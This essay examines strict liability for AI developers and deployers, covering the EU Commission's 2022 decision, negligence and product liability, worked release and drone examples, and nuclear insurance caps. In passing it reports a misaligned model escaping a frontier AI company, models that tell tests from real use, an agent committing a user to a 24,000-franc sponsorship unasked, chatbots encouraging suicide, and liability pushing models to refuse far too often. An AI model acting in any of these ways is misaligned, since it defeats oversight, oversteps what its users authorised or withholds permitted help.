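# Strict liability for AI developers and deployers: the arguments, the European Commission's 2022 decision against it, and its return

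## What strict liability is, and how it differs from negligence and product liability

Strict liability makes a person or company pay for harm it has caused, whether or not it was careless. It belongs to tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured person claim money from whoever is responsible, even if the two never had a contract. In Europe and the United States, the usual rule is negligence, also called fault-based liability, under which victims get compensation only if they show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Legislatures and courts have reserved strict liability mainly for things that remain dangerous even when used carefully, such as explosives, aircraft and nuclear power plants.

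People still disagree about whether strict liability should also cover companies that build or use artificial intelligence. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for a limited list of high-risk AI systems. Two years later the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, chose to ease the victim's burden of proof instead and left strict liability to a later review, according to its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022). Much of the disagreement is about what a victim has to prove.

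### What the victim must prove

If a driver looks at her phone, runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist must prove damage, fault, and a causal link between the two under negligence law. To prove fault, a victim must establish what a careful person would have done and then show that the defendant did not do it, according to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent panel that the Commission set up. The standard of proof varies by country. Common-law courts, such as those in England and the United States, require a probability above 50 percent, while most courts in continental Europe traditionally require something close to certainty. A few EU states have a rebuttable presumption of fault, so once the victim has proved the damage and its cause, the court assumes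 fault unless the defendant disproves it.

If a kettle's handle snaps off and the owner is scalded, product liability requires the owner to prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them. The owner doesn't have to find out who at the factory made a mistake, or how. The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, which a 2024 version replaces, treats a product as defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

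People often call product liability strict liability too, because it does not require fault. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna who co-wrote the Expert Group's report, would reserve the term for liability that rests more or less on causation alone, because a product claim still needs some shortcoming on the producer's side. She adds that one common defence brings product liability closer to fault. In many countries, a producer escapes liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Her narrower usage is more helpful for AI, because a victim who cannot find the defect loses a product claim, just as one who cannot find the fault loses a negligence claim.

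Blasting with explosives is the standard example of strict liability in the narrow sense. The Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, a model jury instruction, makes the blaster liable for any injury or property damage the blasting causes, "regardless of the amount of care used". A neighbour with cracked walls still has to prove the damage and show that the blast caused it. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting*, reprinted by Open Casebook, Maine's highest court adopted strict liability for blasting but sent the case back to the lower court because the two sides disagreed about whether the explosions had damaged the Dyers' property.

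Under strict liability, a defendant can often still raise a defence based on an overwhelming outside event or the victim's own conduct. The Illinois instruction has an optional exception for people who knew the danger and voluntarily exposed themselves to it. Legislators also frequently cap the amount payable.

One accident can give rise to all of these claims. The European Commission gives the example of a traffic victim who sues the driver for fault, the manufacturer for a defect in the vehicle, and the vehicle's owner under strict liability.

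### Where strict liability already applies, and why

In the vast majority of EU countries, the owner of a motor vehicle is strictly liable for the deaths, injuries and property damage it causes, and must carry insurance for them. In Britain and America, by contrast, liability for road accidents depends mostly on negligence. European legislators have imposed strict liability for new technologies since the nineteenth century, first for railways and later for cars, aircraft, power lines, pipelines and nuclear plants. Some countries also adopted a general rule of strict liability for dangerous activities, or made people strictly liable for harm caused by any object in their keeping. The Expert Group found that strict liability for computers and software was "widely unknown" in Europe, apart from narrow cases such as state-run databases.

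The Commission says the usual justification for strict liability is that the liable person "draws a benefit from exposing the public to that risk" and so should bear its cost. The Expert Group cited control as well as benefit. The owner of an ordinary car gains from driving it, decides when and where it goes, and arranges its repairs. On this view, making the owner pay is fair, and it also places the cost on someone who can reduce the risk.

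American judges have reasoned similarly. The South Carolina Supreme Court held a dynamite blaster strictly liable in *Wallace v. A.H. Guion & Co.* According to the treatise chapter *"Dangerous" Activities*, the court stressed that blasting is a business run for profit and that the blaster had brought the danger into the community.

For activities outside special statutes, American courts work largely from the Restatements of Torts. These are summaries of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, and they bind nobody until a court adopts them. Section 20 of the Third Restatement, which a Lewis & Clark Law School handout reprints, imposes strict liability for physical harm from an "abnormally dangerous" activity. An activity is abnormally dangerous if both of these hold:

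- it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care;
- it "is not one of common usage".

Blasting meets both conditions. Driving kills many people, but it fails the common-usage condition because nearly everyone does it. Courts have kept the category small, often by finding that reasonable care would have removed most of the danger.

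The Second Restatement had a looser test, a list of factors that included the value of the activity, which weighed against strict liability. The Third Restatement replaced the list with these two conditions and dropped the value factor, which had been controversial (Simmons 2009). Maine adopted the older test in *Dyer*. In a court that follows that test, an AI company could argue that its product is too useful for strict liability, an argument that section 20 doesn't allow.

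Shavell (2024), a leading economic analyst of tort law, argues that the drafters of the first Restatement appear to have invented the common-usage condition and that courts should drop it. The condition makes strict liability depend, oddly, on how widespread a technology is. A delivery drone might count as uncommon when a town has three of them but not when it has three thousand, even though each drone is just as dangerous.

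Neither American condition concerns difficulty of proof, which carries much more weight in Europe. Wendehorst gives two situations in which legislators impose strict liability: when serious or frequent harm happens without any fault or defect, and when fault or defect would be so hard to prove that many victims would go without compensation. Most of the European argument about AI concerns the second situation.

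### Why AI makes fault and defect hard to prove

The Commission's impact assessment includes a hypothetical accident, which its technical experts worked out in some detail. A fleet of autonomous cleaning robots sweeps a pedestrian zone while one employee watches several of them from a control room. Someone parks a colourful baby stroller in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern. A robot drives into the stroller and slightly injures the baby.

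The experts listed seven possible explanations. The vision system might never have been able to tell the stroller from the banner. Its supplier might have failed to send out a safety update, or the cleaning company might have failed to install one. The employee might not have been watching, or might have had a poor monitoring interface. Someone might have jammed the sensors, hacked the controls, or stuck a pattern on the banner that confuses image-recognition software. Or the update itself might have caused the problem. In that scenario, engineers had raised the confidence the system needs before it treats something as an obstacle, because the robots were leaving too much ground uncleaned, and the camouflaged stroller fell just below the new threshold. Even if we knew that was the cause, it isn't obvious that anybody was careless.

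Three features of AI make it hard to choose among such explanations. First, the robot acted autonomously. Between the last human decision and the collision, it took an action that no person had fixed in advance. Second, machine-learning systems are opaque. Engineers do not write the rules by which such a system turns camera images into movement. The system learns them in training, across what may be more than a billion numerical parameters, and often nobody can say why a given input led to a given output. Third, several companies are involved. The robot's manufacturer, the supplier of its vision system, the firms that provided training data and the cleaning company may each have contributed, and a claimant in negligence has to name one of them and identify its lapse.

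The European Commission thought that an expert witness with access to the robot's logs could perhaps show that the stroller was missing from the list of detected objects and that the raw sensor data looked sound, which would be evidence against jamming. But the systems that plan the robot's path and control its motors are also complex AI models, so the expert might never link a specific input to the collision. A court with a demanding standard of proof might then dismiss every fault-based claim.

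If a human cleaner knocked someone over, negligence would normally be easy to show, and his employer might well have to pay damages. A robot cannot itself be liable, and Wendehorst (2022) points out in *AI liability in Europe* that many courts refuse to treat a machine as they would an employee. The company can therefore end up better off by replacing the cleaner with a robot.

In 2022 the Commission could not measure the size of the problem and acknowledged that it had not yet arisen in any court case. Its evidence was opinion gathered in a public consultation. Of 227 respondents, 167 agreed that victims could struggle to prove their case against opaque and complex AI. Among the 85 businesses, 35 agreed and 24 disagreed.

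Wendehorst herself offers a good reply to the opacity argument in product claims. A robot suddenly knocking a person over may already suggest a defect, and she doubts that a judge would demand a technical analysis of the code. The Commission partly agreed. It thought a defect "should not be difficult to prove" against a manufacturer whose robot had hit a stationary stroller, but it expected much more trouble with claims against the makers of components, including the AI software. Opacity therefore hurts victims most when they sue the software's developer or accuse the company running the machine of carelessness. It matters less when a person makes the final decision, because a court can still judge that person's conduct, as with a doctor who acts on an AI system's diagnosis.

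### Developers, deployers and people who never used the system

Anyone proposing strict liability for AI must decide who should pay. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, builds the AI model or system. The deployer, which older EU texts call the operator or the user, uses the system. In the cleaning example, the deployer is the cleaning company or the city that hired it.

The party that benefited from an older machine usually also controlled it, but with AI these can be different parties. The owner of a self-driving car chooses when and where to travel, while the producer maintains the system and supplies the software that picks the route and speed. Buiten (2022) describes the general effect as a shift of control from users towards producers. The Expert Group tried to address this by recognising two kinds of operator. A "frontend" operator decides on the use of the technology and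 benefits from it, while a "backend" operator keeps defining its features and provides continuing support. The experts wanted strict liability to fall on whichever operator has more control over the risk. A developer that keeps updating its system could be a backend operator under that scheme.

A customer who uses an AI product has usually agreed to terms and may have a contract claim if something goes wrong. Third parties, who do not use the product, have no contract with the companies and never chose to take the risk. The argument from benefit is strongest for them, because they bear part of the danger of an activity that other people profit from.

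### The drone accident

Suppose a delivery company flies drones steered by an AI system that it licenses from a developer. One drone hits a pedestrian who has no dealings with either company, and the injuries cost 400,000 euros. Everyone accepts that the drone caused them, but nobody can show that either company was careless or that the drone or its software was defective. The pedestrian cannot know whether there was no carelessness or defect, or whether the evidence does not reveal it.

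In some countries this case would be easy because aviation law already imposes strict liability for drone accidents, whether or not AI is involved. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Drones and Legal Uncertainties* (Hartmann, Jueptner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a similar accident, in which an autonomous drone strikes a bridge and falls on a passer-by. In England the Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes the aircraft's owner liable without proof of negligence. German air traffic law makes the drone's keeper strictly liable, even if lightning brought the drone down. The keeper is whoever uses the drone for their own account and controls its use. Germany caps the lump sum for bodily injury at 600,000 euros, so the pedestrian there could recover the whole 400,000 from the delivery company. Coverage elsewhere is less complete. Only four EU states are parties to a 1952 international convention on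 damage from foreign aircraft, which may not cover drones, and Wendehorst counts very small drones among the few autonomous devices that Europe's existing strict liability rules may not cover.

The example therefore assumes that no aviation statute applies. The pedestrian's negligence claims against both companies fail because neither company acted carelessly. A product liability claim also fails because there was no defect, so the pedestrian bears the 400,000 euro loss. If strict liability covered the drone, the pedestrian would only have to prove the collision and the injuries, and legislators would have had to decide beforehand whether the delivery company or the developer pays.

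## The arguments for and against, with a worked example

The main economic argument for strict liability depends on the difference between how carefully a company does something risky and how much of it the company does. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules solely by the incentives they give people to reduce accident losses. He judged each rule by the benefit people get from their activities, minus the cost of accidents and of preventing them, and left aside who ends up richer or poorer. He assumed that courts cost nothing to run and that people are risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 1 percent chance of losing 100 dollars the same as a certain loss of 1 dollar.

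### Care and activity level

Lawyers often explain negligence with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand used in a 1947 case about an unattended barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the size of the loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) repeats this test in discussing AI developers and notes that scholars dispute it. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P here means the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of an accident.

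Both rules give a company that can pay its debts a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under negligence, a company that takes these precautions owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability, it pays for every accident, so each of these precautions saves it money.

Negligence and strict liability have different effects on activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity someone does. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer road to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger more pedestrians, but hardly any judge would let a jury call the detour negligent, so a careful driver can ignore that danger. Under strict liability, he would have to pay for anyone he hit, so he would take the longer road only if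 the view was worth more to him than the added risk to other people. The delivery company in the drone accident makes the same kind of choice when it decides how many flights to run.

This advantage is clearest when victims can do little to protect themselves. Strict liability works less well when victims' own behaviour affects the risk, because people who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid the danger.

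### A release that costs society half a million dollars

Suppose an AI developer can earn 6 million dollars by releasing a new model. The model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders 1 billion dollars. Extra safety work would cost 1.5 million and cut that chance to 0.5 percent. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, would fall from 10 million to 5 million. The work would cost 1.5 million and prevent 5 million of expected harm, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent under Hand's test.

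The table gives the expected gain or loss from each choice, in millions of dollars, assuming that a liable developer pays in full.

| Choice | Developer under negligence | Developer under strict liability | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release without the safety work | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Release with the safety work | +4.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Under negligence, the developer does the safety work, releases the model and keeps 4.5 million. The remaining 5 million of expected harm falls on potential victims, who have no claim because the developer was careful. Society loses 0.5 million overall. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that 5 million itself, which is more than the 4.5 million it would gain, so it does not release the model.

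### Whether negligence can reach the decision to release

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil listed the need to prove negligence among the main failings of current law. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that courts applying negligence law examine individual precautions and cannot fault the decision to go ahead with a dangerous activity. If a model harms people through behaviour "that current science cannot predict or prevent", a court cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

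Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes the law. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be a failure of care, and courts already judge comparable decisions. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also doubts that jurors would sympathise with a developer that said nobody could have prevented its model from encouraging a child's suicide. He found no AI company that had tried this defence. In the cases he looked at, the companies said they had taken reasonable precautions.

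He is probably right about flagrant cases, but the worked example is not flagrant. After the safety work, the remaining risk is 0.5 percent, and the release breaks even for society at 0.45 percent. A jury would have to tell those two figures apart and know what the release was worth. Under strict liability, the developer makes the estimate and loses its own money if it is wrong. The economist Mario Rizzo made a more general version of this point in 1980. According to the summary *The Economics of Strict Liability*, he preferred strict liability because uncertainty about technological change prevents courts from working out which conduct is efficient.

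An article in Lawfare, an American site on law and security, explains that courts treat a breach of industry standards or best practice as strong evidence of negligence. Industry practice helps courts judge whether a company took enough precautions, but is less helpful for judging whether the whole industry is releasing too much.

### When the developer cannot pay

Now suppose the developer has only 200 million dollars, so an accident would bankrupt it and leave most of the harm unpaid. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Under strict liability, its expected payment is 2 million without the safety work and 1 million with it. The work costs 1.5 million and saves the developer only 1 million, so it releases the model without the work and society loses 4 million. Under negligence, doing the work removes the whole 2 million of expected liability, so the developer still does it and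 society loses only 0.5 million.

How much the developer can pay therefore decides what strict liability achieves. With these numbers:

- a developer with less than 300 million dollars releases and skips the safety work;
- one with between 300 and 900 million does the work and releases;
- only one with more than 900 million holds the model back.

Negligence stops working too, at a lower level. A developer with less than 150 million would rather risk bankruptcy than pay for the work.

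Ramakrishnan considers this a serious objection to strict liability for catastrophes, which could bankrupt even the richest AI companies. In one of his examples, a developer worth 5 billion dollars might cause 200 billion dollars of harm. A basic safety programme costs 10 million dollars and lowers the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. An advanced one costs 50 million and lowers it to 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs 200 million and lowers it to 0.1 percent. He says negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes.

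His numbers support this for the advanced programme but not for the comprehensive one. With no safety programme, the developer's expected liability is 2 percent of 5 billion, or 100 million, so it has no financial reason to spend 200 million to avoid it. If courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would do best to buy the basic one and accept the risk of being sued. If they demanded only the advanced programme, it would comply. Demanding the comprehensive programme could therefore lead to less safety than demanding the advanced one, even though the comprehensive programme is by far the best of the three for society.

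The advantage of negligence also depends on a careless developer paying for every accident that follows. In principle, though, victims must show that the missing precaution would have prevented their accident. The safety work in the first example prevents only half of the accidents. If courts could identify that half and awarded damages only for it, the developer with 200 million would again save only 1 million by spending 1.5 million, and negligence would give it too little reason to do the safety work, just as strict liability does.

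Ramakrishnan warns that a developer already facing a ruinous claim might also gamble on even riskier projects in the hope of earning enough to survive. Governments can require insurance so that money is available to pay claims, and they often pair this requirement with caps on liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether insurers could also make frontier developers safer, but it does not choose between liability rules.

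### Benefits to other people and the innovation objection

If the developer that can pay in full releases a model that also gives other people 3 million dollars of benefit for free, releasing it with the safety work leaves society 2.5 million dollars better off. The developer earns nothing from that extra benefit, so under strict liability it still expects to lose 0.5 million dollars and withholds the model, whereas under negligence it releases it.

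Ramakrishnan thinks this objection is powerful for general-purpose models, because they will probably have many benefits that their makers cannot charge for. He expects strict liability to affect both whether companies release models and the details of how those models behave. For example, a developer that must pay whenever someone uses an answer about medicine doses for self-harm has good reason to make its model refuse far too often. He adds that liability probably drove some useful vaccines off the market, until American legislators shielded the manufacturers.

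In the worked example, any subsidy above 0.5 million would make the release profitable under strict liability. Shavell calls strict liability combined with subsidies "the right response in principle" in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), which Ramakrishnan quotes, and Weil agrees. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from disabling the particular answers that expose it to lawsuits. A subsidy precise enough to do that would need expertise that governments lack, and he thinks no legislature is likely to enact one soon. His reply is strong for chatbots that answer millions of different questions, but weaker for a delivery drone, because its benefits go mostly to paying customers.

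Some people worry more broadly that liability would reduce innovation. In *How Should AI Liability Work*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues that software companies have long had an implicit "liability wall" because most tort law concerns physical harm. He credits software with much of America's growth over two decades and fears that tort liability could halt its dynamism. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, worries more about unpredictability. If courts have no method for dividing responsibility between users and developers, companies may innovate less or move to friendlier jurisdictions. Both concerns also apply to negligence. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that a higher standard of care for specialised AI agents could lead OpenAI and Google to avoid building them.

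The standard answer to the innovation objection appears in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case about a traction engine. The judge reasoned that if a dangerous machine earns too little to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. This conclusion holds in the first version of the worked example, but not in the version with 3 million of outside benefits. To use the innovation objection against strict liability in particular, a critic has to identify benefits that the developer cannot capture, not just lost profit.

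Small firms complicate the objection because a developer with few assets has little to lose under strict liability. In the example, the rich developer withdraws. Small firms would bear the full burden if they had to buy insurance for the whole billion dollars. A fair premium would then be at least 5 million dollars, more than the release earns after safety costs. That would drive a small firm out of the market, but only because it could no longer leave its victims to bear most of the harm.

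### Proof and compensation

The opacity of AI systems also strengthens the case for strict liability, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls a viable path where nobody can identify or assign fault. American law offers a precedent. According to another Lawfare article, courts moved towards strict liability for defective products in the mid-twentieth century, when the California judge Roger Traynor observed that ordinary people could no longer understand or inspect how factories made things.

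Ramakrishnan thinks opacity is less of an obstacle than this suggests. A court can decide whether a surgeon was careless without tracing what happened in the surgeon's brain, and it can likewise judge an AI company by looking at its testing, safety policies, decision to release and the system's accident rate. He is more worried about expert witnesses. Many of the independent specialists who test frontier models used to work for the companies and may still own shares in them, and their organisations depend on those companies for access.

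For clear malfunctions, he proposes a change within negligence law. If a model behaves in an obviously flawed way, such as by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury should be able to find the developer negligent on that fact alone. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. American courts already draw similar inferences in other accidents under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself").

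In the drone accident, a court that regarded flying into a pedestrian as a malfunction would let a jury infer carelessness. Under the stronger version, the pedestrian would recover the 400,000 euros unless the companies could prove they had been careful. If they could, the pedestrian would still get nothing. Ramakrishnan accepts that some form of strict liability may be justified for egregious malfunctions, but he objects to extending it to cases such as a medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

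Causation is harder to prove. Weil points out that a victim who proves that a developer tested too little must also prove that more testing would have prevented the injury. In the worked example, the safety work would have prevented exactly half of the accidents, which falls just short of the American standard of proof. A court could therefore dismiss every claim against a plainly negligent developer, and a developer that foresaw this would skip the work.

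Ramakrishnan replies that American courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan also speculates that judges would become stricter about causation if victims no longer presented evidence of fault. But victims can't be sure before they sue that a court will be lenient. Under strict liability, they wouldn't have to prove that negligence caused the harm, though they would still have to link the harm to a particular AI system.

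### Fairness to bystanders

The argument from benefit, like the one from incentives, supports making companies pay. Deven Desai, a professor of business law at Georgia Tech, argues in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that strict liability could restrain the risky parts of the industry while still letting it supply the tools people want. It would also shift risk from society to companies that hope for vast revenues. The pedestrian in the drone accident is a clear case for that shift.

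Critics answer that it is unfair to hold a company liable when it did everything it reasonably could. But someone has to bear the loss, and the pedestrian did nothing wrong either. Ramakrishnan says that both tort law and ordinary moral thinking are divided over when fairness calls for strict liability. He largely sets the question aside, partly because he thinks the scale of a possible catastrophe, such as a biological one, may matter more than justice between two litigants. He adds that if strict liability keeps a useful defensive tool off the market, the people the tool would have protected are bystanders too.

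### Whether liability discourages developers from investigating risks

A company that tests its product for dangers may create evidence for people who later sue it. The evidence can help them prove that the product caused their injury, and it can show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages, an extra award meant to punish. Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially troubling for AI, because society relies on developers to discover what frontier models might do. Regulators require drug and car makers to run tests, but he sees no comparable regime for AI development. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary, and that testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

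Strict liability removes one reason for a company to stay ignorant of the dangers of its AI system. A victim no longer has to show what the company knew or should have known, so the company gains no defence by not looking. The company also has a direct interest in learning about any danger that could cause harm it would have to pay for.

But Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability strengthens a company's incentive to avoid evidence that its model caused harm. If victims need to prove only that the model harmed them, such evidence is worth more to them and costs the company more. Evidence of wrongdoing would still matter, because juries could use it to award punitive damages. He concludes that strict liability is better in one respect and worse in another, and that any duty to compensate will discourage some investigation.

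He suggests that legislators could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harm or to hire independent evaluators, but he ultimately thinks society needs regulation that forces companies to investigate before anyone is hurt. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that liability works better when companies know more about a risk than the authorities do, and that regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or might never face a lawsuit. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable but objects to people who present liability as a reason not to regulate.

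### Misuse and open-weight models

Many of the harms people fear from AI involve someone deliberately using it to hurt others. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the loss, a result he thinks virtually every court would reject. The risk would also be difficult to insure because a general-purpose model can be misused in so many ways.

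Weil and another legal scholar, Renee Henson, defend a narrower rule for especially dangerous AI. It could cover the ability to design new pathogens, for instance, but not the ability to send emails quickly. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could define which abilities are dangerous enough to include. A model might be able to attack a power grid on its own, find weaknesses in sophisticated software, or find them only in simple software. These abilities create different degrees of danger, which he says negligence law already takes into account. Legislators could still set a rough boundary, as they did for aircraft and pipelines, but they would have to revise it often as models improve and as defenders come to need the same abilities as attackers.

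Misuse also complicates negligence claims, because a developer can argue that the criminal's act broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only if the criminal used a sophisticated jailbreak (a method of getting round a model's safeguards). The developer might also have to prove that its safeguards were sufficient.

Anyone can run or alter an open-weight model without supervision, because the developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. If someone uses such a model in a cyberattack, the victims may never find out which model was involved, whereas access through the developer's own servers leaves records. Ramakrishnan observes that a developer facing strict liability can therefore reduce its expected payments by publishing the weights, even though this is the more dangerous kind of release.

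In the worked example, suppose victims could trace only one in five accidents to a model with published weights. Under strict liability, the developer's expected payment would be 2 million without the safety work and 1 million with it, the same as for the developer that had only 200 million. It would publish the weights and skip the work. Under negligence, a developer also benefits from being hard to trace, but a court might find that publishing the weights was itself careless. Publication also has benefits, since outside researchers can study the model and defenders can use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. A court can take these benefits into account under negligence, but would not under strict liability.

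### Explosives, wild animals and AI

Supporters of strict liability often compare AI with things that already carry it. Desai, in The Conversation, begins with *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the British case of 1868 behind the American rule on abnormally dangerous activities. The court held that someone who keeps a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does. He thinks a lawyer could use this ruling against a company that loses control of AI software it was supposed to keep isolated, and that AI companies' own warnings about their models would help the case.

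Critics say that comparing advanced AI to dynamite or tigers assumes that AI is similarly dangerous, which is the point in dispute. People have seen the harm that dynamite and tigers do, whereas experts still disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Cecil Abungu, who has argued against strict liability for advanced AI, says it is very hard to persuade anyone to adopt it without showing that the risk is "super high". Critics also object that AI, unlike trains or chemicals, acts autonomously. This objection doesn't apply to the comparison with wild animals, which also act without a human decision and whose keepers are strictly liable partly for that reason.

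Ramakrishnan reports the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a frontier AI company and causing trouble outside. This resembles *Rylands* much more closely than a chatbot giving bad advice does. He still sees two legal obstacles in the United States. American courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them, so the maker of a gun is not strictly liable for a shooting. The exception for activities in common usage would also become harder to avoid as more companies build equally dangerous models. Desai accepts that common usage is a "hitch" but thinks it matters less for a rogue system that most people cannot obtain. Legislators could remove both obstacles by statute.

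### Developer or deployer

The economic model has so far included only one company. When several companies can reduce a risk, the usual advice is to place liability on whichever can do so at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this advice to AI agents and adds that any party left free of liability will invest too little in safety. According to the paper, current law exposes the person who approves an agent's final step to liability but often doesn't reach whoever designed the component that caused the error.

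Some people in the industry want to exempt developers of general-purpose models from liability. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that only particular applications should give rise to liability, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to exempt developers entirely from liability for misuse, but he agrees that they should not always pay for downstream harm. If a university carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, he would normally hold only the university liable.

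Yao would decide liability case by case, using the logs that record what the user asked for and what the agent did. In one of his cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. For Yao, the important question is whether Heyneman had authorised such a commitment or the agent had chosen that route without presenting it to him. This is a sensible way to divide a loss between a user and a developer who both have access to the logs, but it is much less useful to an injured stranger who wants to know whom to sue.

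In the drone example, the delivery company decides how many flights to make and which streets to fly over, while the developer decides how the software detects people. Making only the delivery company strictly liable would encourage it to fly less, but the developer would bear some of the cost only if the licence contract passed it back. Making only the developer liable would create the reverse problem. If each were liable for the whole amount, the pedestrian could collect the 400,000 euros from either company, and the two could divide the cost between themselves.

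## Nuclear power as a precedent: strict liability, caps and insurance

In most countries with reactors, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for all of the damage from an accident, usually without proof of fault, and must carry insurance. Someone hurt by an accident therefore does not have to work out which of the plant's many suppliers was to blame. Legislators wrote these rules in the 1950s and 1960s for an industry that had almost no accident history and might cause a disaster too large for any one company to pay for. Several writers on AI want to copy them for the same reasons.

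### How the nuclear rules work

Two treaties set the pattern outside the United States: the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly in western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to all members of the United Nations. Tran (2026) describes their common features in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*. The operator is strictly liable, and victims can claim from nobody else, which lawyers call channelling. Victims sue in the country where the accident happened. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security. Claims expire, generally after ten years for property damage and thirty for injuries under the updated Paris rules.

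Channelling saves victims a long search for the right defendant, but a valve manufacturer whose carelessness causes an accident owes them nothing. Tran notes that Germany and Austria contested this during the drafting of the Paris Convention.

The American system, which Congress created in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reaches a similar result less directly. State tort law still decides who is liable, but the operator's cover pays for anyone who turns out to be, so the money comes from one place. Since 1966, if the federal regulator declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", defendants also lose the defence that they were careful. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* sets out the current layers of cover:

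- Each plant buys 500 million dollars of private insurance, for which the average site paid about 1.5 million in 2025.
- If the damage is greater, every operator in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about 158 million for each of its reactors, no matter whose reactor failed. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this raises about 15 billion.
- If that is still too little, each operator pays up to 5 percent more, or about 7.9 million per reactor.

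The operators owe nothing beyond roughly 16.3 billion dollars, and Congress decides whether to provide more. The second layer costs them little until one of them has an accident, because the U.S. Code (2018) defers most or all of the premium until then.

Claims from the worst American nuclear accident used only part of the first layer of insurance. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, private insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, including legal costs.

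A $20 billion accident would exhaust every layer of coverage. The plant's insurers would pay the first $500 million, the country's operators would together pay about $15 billion and then a surcharge of $750 million, and Congress or the victims would bear the remaining $3.7 billion or so. If the plant had a single reactor, the company that caused the accident would contribute about $166 million from its own funds, less than 1 percent of the damage. An equally small operator across the country would pay the same. The company at fault would also lose its reactor, but liability would provide very little of its incentive to be careful.

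Other countries have chosen different amounts. The table uses figures for large power reactors from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026). The table's American total is slightly lower than the regulator's because it leaves out a retired reactor that still belongs to the scheme.

| Country | Cap on the operator's liability | Security the operator must hold |
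|---|---|---|
| United States | $15.35 billion, plus surcharge | $500 million, plus its share of the second layer |
| France | €700 million | €700 million |
| United Kingdom | rising to €1.2 billion | rising to €1.2 billion |
| Germany | none | €2.5 billion |
| Japan | none | ¥120 billion |

In France, the state covers damage between 700 million and 1.2 billion euros, and the countries that belong to a supplementary convention jointly add another 300 million.

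### Whether the cap is a subsidy

The American regulator says the cap helped encourage private investment in nuclear power. Critics call it a subsidy. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing 100 billion dollars of damage. The expected harm is 1 million dollars a year, but the industry would never pay more than 16.3 billion dollars for an accident, so its expected bill is only 163,000 dollars a year. Victims or taxpayers bear the other 837,000. Any estimate of the real subsidy is shaky because it depends on the probability of accidents that have never happened in America.

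A liability cap affects incentives the same way a shortage of assets does. In the earlier AI release example, a cap of 500 million dollars would lead even a rich developer to do the safety work and then release a model that costs society more than it is worth.

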